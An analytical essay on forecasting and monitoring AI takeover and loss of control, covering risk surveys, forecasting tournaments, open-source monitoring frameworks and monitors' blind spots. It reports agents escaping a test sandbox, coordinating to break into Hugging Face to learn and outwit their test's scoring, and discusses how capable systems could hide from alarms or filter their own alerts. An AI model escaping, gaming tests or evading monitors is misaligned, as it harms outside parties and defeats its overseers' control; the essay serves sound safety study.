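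The survey shows a similar effect with a more concrete subject. Researchers in the latest round gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts instead asked when machines could do every *occupation*, the date was 2098. In 2023 the two dates had been more than 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). "Disempowerment" is much vaguer than "occupation", so there is little reason to expect more consistent answers about it.

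The results also depend on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question, but they had chosen to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' exact question. The 10% figure matches the researchers' median but adds little evidence, because such models learn from text that includes earlier surveys and the debate about them.

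### Objections to asking for a number

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that wording the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. A rival survey avoided this by asking AI researchers an open question about their concerns. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% said they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, while 11% said malicious use and 7% said jobs.

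The two results are compatible, because someone can put a 10% chance on a disaster and still worry more about something more likely. The objection applies more to headlines that treat the median as a measured risk than to the survey itself, since respondents could answer zero. But neither survey included a question about what people would have lost control of, or to whom.

AI Impacts' questions about specific scenarios are more informative on that point. Portfolio reports that 46% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI system with badly set goals, while around 70% had the same level of concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The researchers were more concerned about a human controller than an AI one, but the headline question may not count human controllers.

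### Catastrophes that forecasters can count

Forecasting tournaments need an outcome that everyone will recognise, and organisers usually choose a number of deaths. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

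Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for 2100. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.13% and of extinction at 0.38%, while the AI experts gave 12% and 3%. In spring 2026 the institute again used deaths as the threshold, asking a new panel about an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's people.

In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to find out why they disagreed so much. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify evidence that would change their minds. The concerned group, made up of AI experts, gave a median chance of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found, which would be settled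 by 2030, was expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point.

The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much less about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, which included extinction, severe falls in population and very low well-being. The concerned group gave these a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. Both the outcome and the period changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the original disagreement came from the definition.

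That definition covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", which meant that annual world output stayed below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The institute had wanted something closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential catastrophe, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but it could not write satisfactory criteria for either. Its advisers in the concerned camp thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what worried them.

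One critic replied that the definition captured only about a quarter of the AI catastrophe he expected. He thought the economy would probably boom after a takeover and that the AI systems would keep some people alive. In one of his scenarios, AI systems take over a laboratory, form a partnership with a powerful country and gradually gain control of it, without having a reason to kill large numbers of people. In another, they obtain legal rights, respect people's property and earn most of the world's wealth. He accepted that people might disagree about how bad these outcomes were.

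Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 20%, and thought a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction or collapse, would therefore answer 5% to the institute's question. A reader could mistake this for disagreement with a colleague who answered 20% to a question about takeover.

The critic suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. The institute found this promising, and the question does distinguish living comfortably from being secure. But AI systems might be able to kill people without being able to govern them, so the test would work better with a second condition, such as whether AI systems could also stop a government from passing and enforcing a law they opposed.

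*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts in late 2025, came closer to including control. In a Delphi study, experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. They judged power centralisation to be among the five most severe risks. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The last condition could cover a bloodless coup, but the financial one is low enough that Hurricane Katrina would have met it.

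| Question | What has to happen | Would a peaceful, permanent AI takeover count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | If the respondent thinks it severe enough |
| 2022 tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of people die within five years | No |
| 2022 tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people are left | No |
| Adversarial collaboration | Extinction, or collapse for a million years | No |
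| Delphi study | Deaths, financial losses, or damage to democracy or privacy | Probably, as damage to democracy |

Public statements by researchers have the same limitation. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about half. Their estimates don't cover a future in which people survive but have no power.

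### A forecast that nobody may be free to score

*Resolving* a forecasting question means declaring what happened, so that forecasters can be scored or paid. After a complete takeover, the people who would resolve the question may no longer be free to report the answer, even if the question was perfectly worded.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an independent panel declares that AI has taken over by 2040. Every trader thinks there is a 20% chance of a takeover, but only a 5% chance that a free panel and usable money would exist after one. The contract is then worth

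0.20 × 0.05 = $0.01

and an observer who read the price as a probability would conclude that traders put the risk at 1%. Reputation creates the same incentive. In every future where someone can still publish forecasters' scores, complete takeover has not happened, so whoever said 0% gets the best score. Someone who honestly said 20% would look worse each year, even if 20% had been reasonable.

*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, proposes a "resolution council" to judge questions whose answers have no clear source. It marks some questions as possibly unresolvable, including how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover would come from the first AI model trained at 10 to 100,000 times the scale of GPT-4. It notes that a council wouldn't necessarily know more about this than the forecasters. After a takeover, the council might also be afraid to answer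 truthfully or might have been deceived, in which case its declaration that nothing had happened would be worthless.

The difficulty grows with the scope of control. If a president used AI to seize one country, judges abroad could still confirm it. They would have more trouble if he controlled most of the world. If an AI regime were worldwide, nobody would be left outside it to judge.

For forecasts about years after 2030, the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn points for predicting what other experts and superforecasters will forecast. Forecasts can then be scored even if the question is never resolved, but the method rewards knowing what other people think, so nobody would lose points for a mistaken belief that the whole group shared. Superforecasters scored better than the experts because they were better at predicting one another. The best-scoring fifth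 of superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Hadshar says that this would justify giving more weight to low estimates if reciprocal scores track accuracy, but there is too little evidence to tell.

It may be better to ask about changes that people can check while they are still free to do so. *AI safety forecasting questions* includes several questions of this kind, such as what share of GDP will go to salaries in 2035 and how many working hours people will spend overseeing AI. Both are relevant to independence because they indicate how much the economy still needs people, though neither measures takeover itself.

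### Two ways of escaping control

Monitoring aims to detect changes as they happen rather than predict them. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how far open-source intelligence could help. Such intelligence is gathered from sources that outsiders can reach, such as public records and internet registries. The researchers interviewed 14 specialists, some of whom had tracked weapons programmes or human rights abuses.

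They describe two threats. A **power-seeking agent** escapes from the computers where it was supposed to run and acquires money or computing power for itself. In June 2026 they thought that AI systems had not yet fully demonstrated the abilities this would take. In an **institutional compromise**, an organisation deploys an AI agent legitimately and the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. They think this needs no new abilities, and cite the outage caused by Amazon's Kiro as an example of how it could begin. The two threats roughly correspond to active and passive loss of control, though an agent inside an institution could also work against its operators.

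They list 12 observable traces, which the table groups into six types. They don't link the traces to the five dimensions of control, so the table's column on dimensions is an inference, as are most of the possible errors it lists.

| What a monitor looks at | Dimension it bears on | What could cause a false alarm | What could cause a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with AI that users publish | Exclusivity, if the system resists correction | A user provokes or invents the behaviour | The system behaves well when users might share the exchange |
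| Work that goes far beyond the task, or explanations that hide its scope | Depth, if the system decides things nobody asked it to | Careless instructions to a thorough system | The system keeps each step modest |
| Network traffic, unexpected copies, leaked keys, suppliers' security | Independence and durability, since copies are harder to shut down | An engineer sets up a backup | The system runs entirely on its owner's computers |
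| Budgets, purchases and official filings | Depth and independence, as institutions come to rely on AI | An agency buys software it hardly uses | Staff hand over decisions without buying anything |
| Databases of AI incidents | Scope of known failures | Many people report one minor fault | Victims stay silent |
| Chains of decisions, and work at an inhuman pace | Depth | Ordinary software runs overnight | The system copies office hours |

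The specialists trusted outputs more than timing, because an AI system can easily imitate human working hours. One sign they endorsed was a mismatch between ability and goal, such as an attack as sophisticated as a government's in pursuit of something trivial. Another was doing far more than a task required. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already monitors published conversations through its Loss of Control Observatory, which has documented hundreds of incidents from transcripts users shared.

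The most promising technical warning sign that Bollinger and colleagues describe depends on where AI models run. An agent on a small rented server usually can't run the most capable models there, so it has to send each step of its reasoning to one of a few large cloud providers, which can see the traffic. Bollinger and colleagues call this the inference chokepoint (inference means running a trained model to get answers). But most of the companies that can see the traffic aren't looking for AI escapes, and an agent that can run on local hardware avoids the chokepoint.

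Any such monitor would also produce many false alarms, because real escapes are presumably rare. Suppose a million AI agents are running and ten of them have escaped. A monitor that catches 90% of escaped agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 10,009 alerts, of which nine would be real. Investigators would have to check more than a thousand alerts for each escaped agent they found. Bollinger and colleagues concede that open sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and that nobody had yet tested their framework on a confirmed case.

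### Watching the system or the people around it

Other frameworks test the AI system directly. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) uses ideas from criminology to assess whether a system has a motive, the ability to act on it, and the means to evade monitoring. It distinguishes five kinds of motive: curiosity beyond what people authorised, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouritism towards AI, and telling people what they want to hear. Scoring motive, ability and evasion separately helps to locate a problem, since a system that has a motive to avoid shutdown but cannot evade monitoring needs a different response from one that can.

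These scores describe what a system might do, but how much it controls depends on where people deploy it. A system with a strong drive for self-preservation might control nothing if it only recommends films, while one with no improper motive might set a country's food prices because ministers asked it to. Of the five dimensions, the framework mostly measures threats to exclusivity. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so testing could also miss dangerous abilities.

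Changes in how people supervise AI may provide earlier warning signs. Bollinger and colleagues found that operators tend to check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful, lose track of what it has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* recommends regular audits, and checks whenever an organisation changes a system. A lack of audits is also a warning sign, because weaknesses can build up for years before something triggers a failure.

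For example, a hospital could record how often its doctors reject an AI system's advice. If the rate fell from 12% to 1%, the system might have improved, or the doctors might have stopped reading the advice. The hospital could find out which by inserting some advice it knew to be wrong, with safeguards for patients, and counting how much the doctors caught. This would measure depth more directly than any test of the AI system alone.

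### The attack on Hugging Face

A real case came less than three weeks after *Signals in the Noise* appeared, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, summarises the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to outwit it. OpenAI had not authorised them to leave the test, organise with one another or enter Hugging Face's systems.

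The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report of August 2026, the company worked out that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain them. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article adds that the OpenAI researchers running the test had not known about the breach.

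Several of the 12 traces fit the attack. The agents made unexpected connections to an outside company, and breaking into a real business to score well on a test is a striking mismatch between ability and goal. But outsiders would have had difficulty using those traces. The agents were in an internal test, so they had no users who could publish transcripts. Only someone with access to the systems the agents used could see their messages. The agents presumably did their reasoning on OpenAI's own service, so traffic to it might have looked like part of the test. Hugging Face could detect an intruder, but that did not reveal who the intruder was.

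The attack scores very low as a case of control. Its scope was part of one company's computer systems, and it had almost no depth, because Hugging Face's managers still hired staff, signed contracts and decided what the company would do next. The agents' control was not exclusive, because OpenAI could stop them once it knew about them. They also depended on computers that OpenAI owned and powered, and their access lasted days.

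Unauthorised access lets an intruder use some of a computer's functions, but it doesn't make an organisation's staff obey him. A thief with a minister's password might read her letters and even send a false order, but he would control the ministry only if officials kept carrying out his orders and nobody could overrule him. Attackers don't gain this kind of control just by coordinating with one another. The 700 agents organised one another, but nothing suggests that anyone outside their group obeyed them. About 500 of the agents did not join the attack, so agents from one developer do not always act together.

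The attack is stronger evidence about monitoring. A leading AI company failed to notice hundreds of its agents working together against another business during a test designed to measure such skills. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, more than three months before the company announced the break-ins.

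On Stix and colleagues' scale, the Hugging Face attack was presumably a Deviation, since nothing suggests that it caused more than $1 billion in damage. They leave open which Deviations are warning shots for something worse, and how to quantify disempowerment that doesn't involve extinction. One way to judge a warning shot is by how much would have to change before the same behaviour led to control. These agents would have needed computers that OpenAI couldn't switch off, and a hold over something people depended on. An incident in which agents had obtained either would be a much more serious warning, even if it caused less damage.

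### Warnings that a takeover could suppress

Almost all these indicators track what AI systems do or could do. Of the 12 traces, only budgets, purchases and official filings directly show how institutions change. A monitor looking for unauthorised behaviour would miss gradual disempowerment, because somebody authorises each step. It could also miss an AI-enabled coup, in which the AI systems might do exactly what their owner told them.

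A system planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would be harder still to detect, because it would suppress these signs. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeover attempt is under way, and has an alarm that stays silent 95% of the time when there is no attempt. If a clumsy system would set off the alarm in 80% of attempts, silence should lower the observer's estimate to about 2%. If the system could hide well enough to set it off in only 10% of attempts, silence should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%. A silent alarm is therefore very little evidence that the most capable systems are not attempting a takeover, even if it would detect most attempts by weaker ones.

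The monitors may also rely on AI, since no human team could read 70,000 messages quickly. If the system under suspicion helped to sort the alerts, it could leave out the important ones. Advisers in Vietnam may have had a motive to inflate the grades they reported, but their superiors could visit the hamlets. A government would similarly need checks that did not pass through the AI system, such as paper records, separate computers and staff who could inspect a data centre in person.

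It could also test its own power directly. A city might switch off the AI system that manages its deliveries for two days each year, without warning, and see whether people could keep the shops supplied. If they couldn't, the city would know it depended on the system, even if the system had behaved perfectly. Success would show only that the city could manage for two days, since a system planning a later takeover could accept the shutdown and wait. The drills would have to begin before the point of no return.
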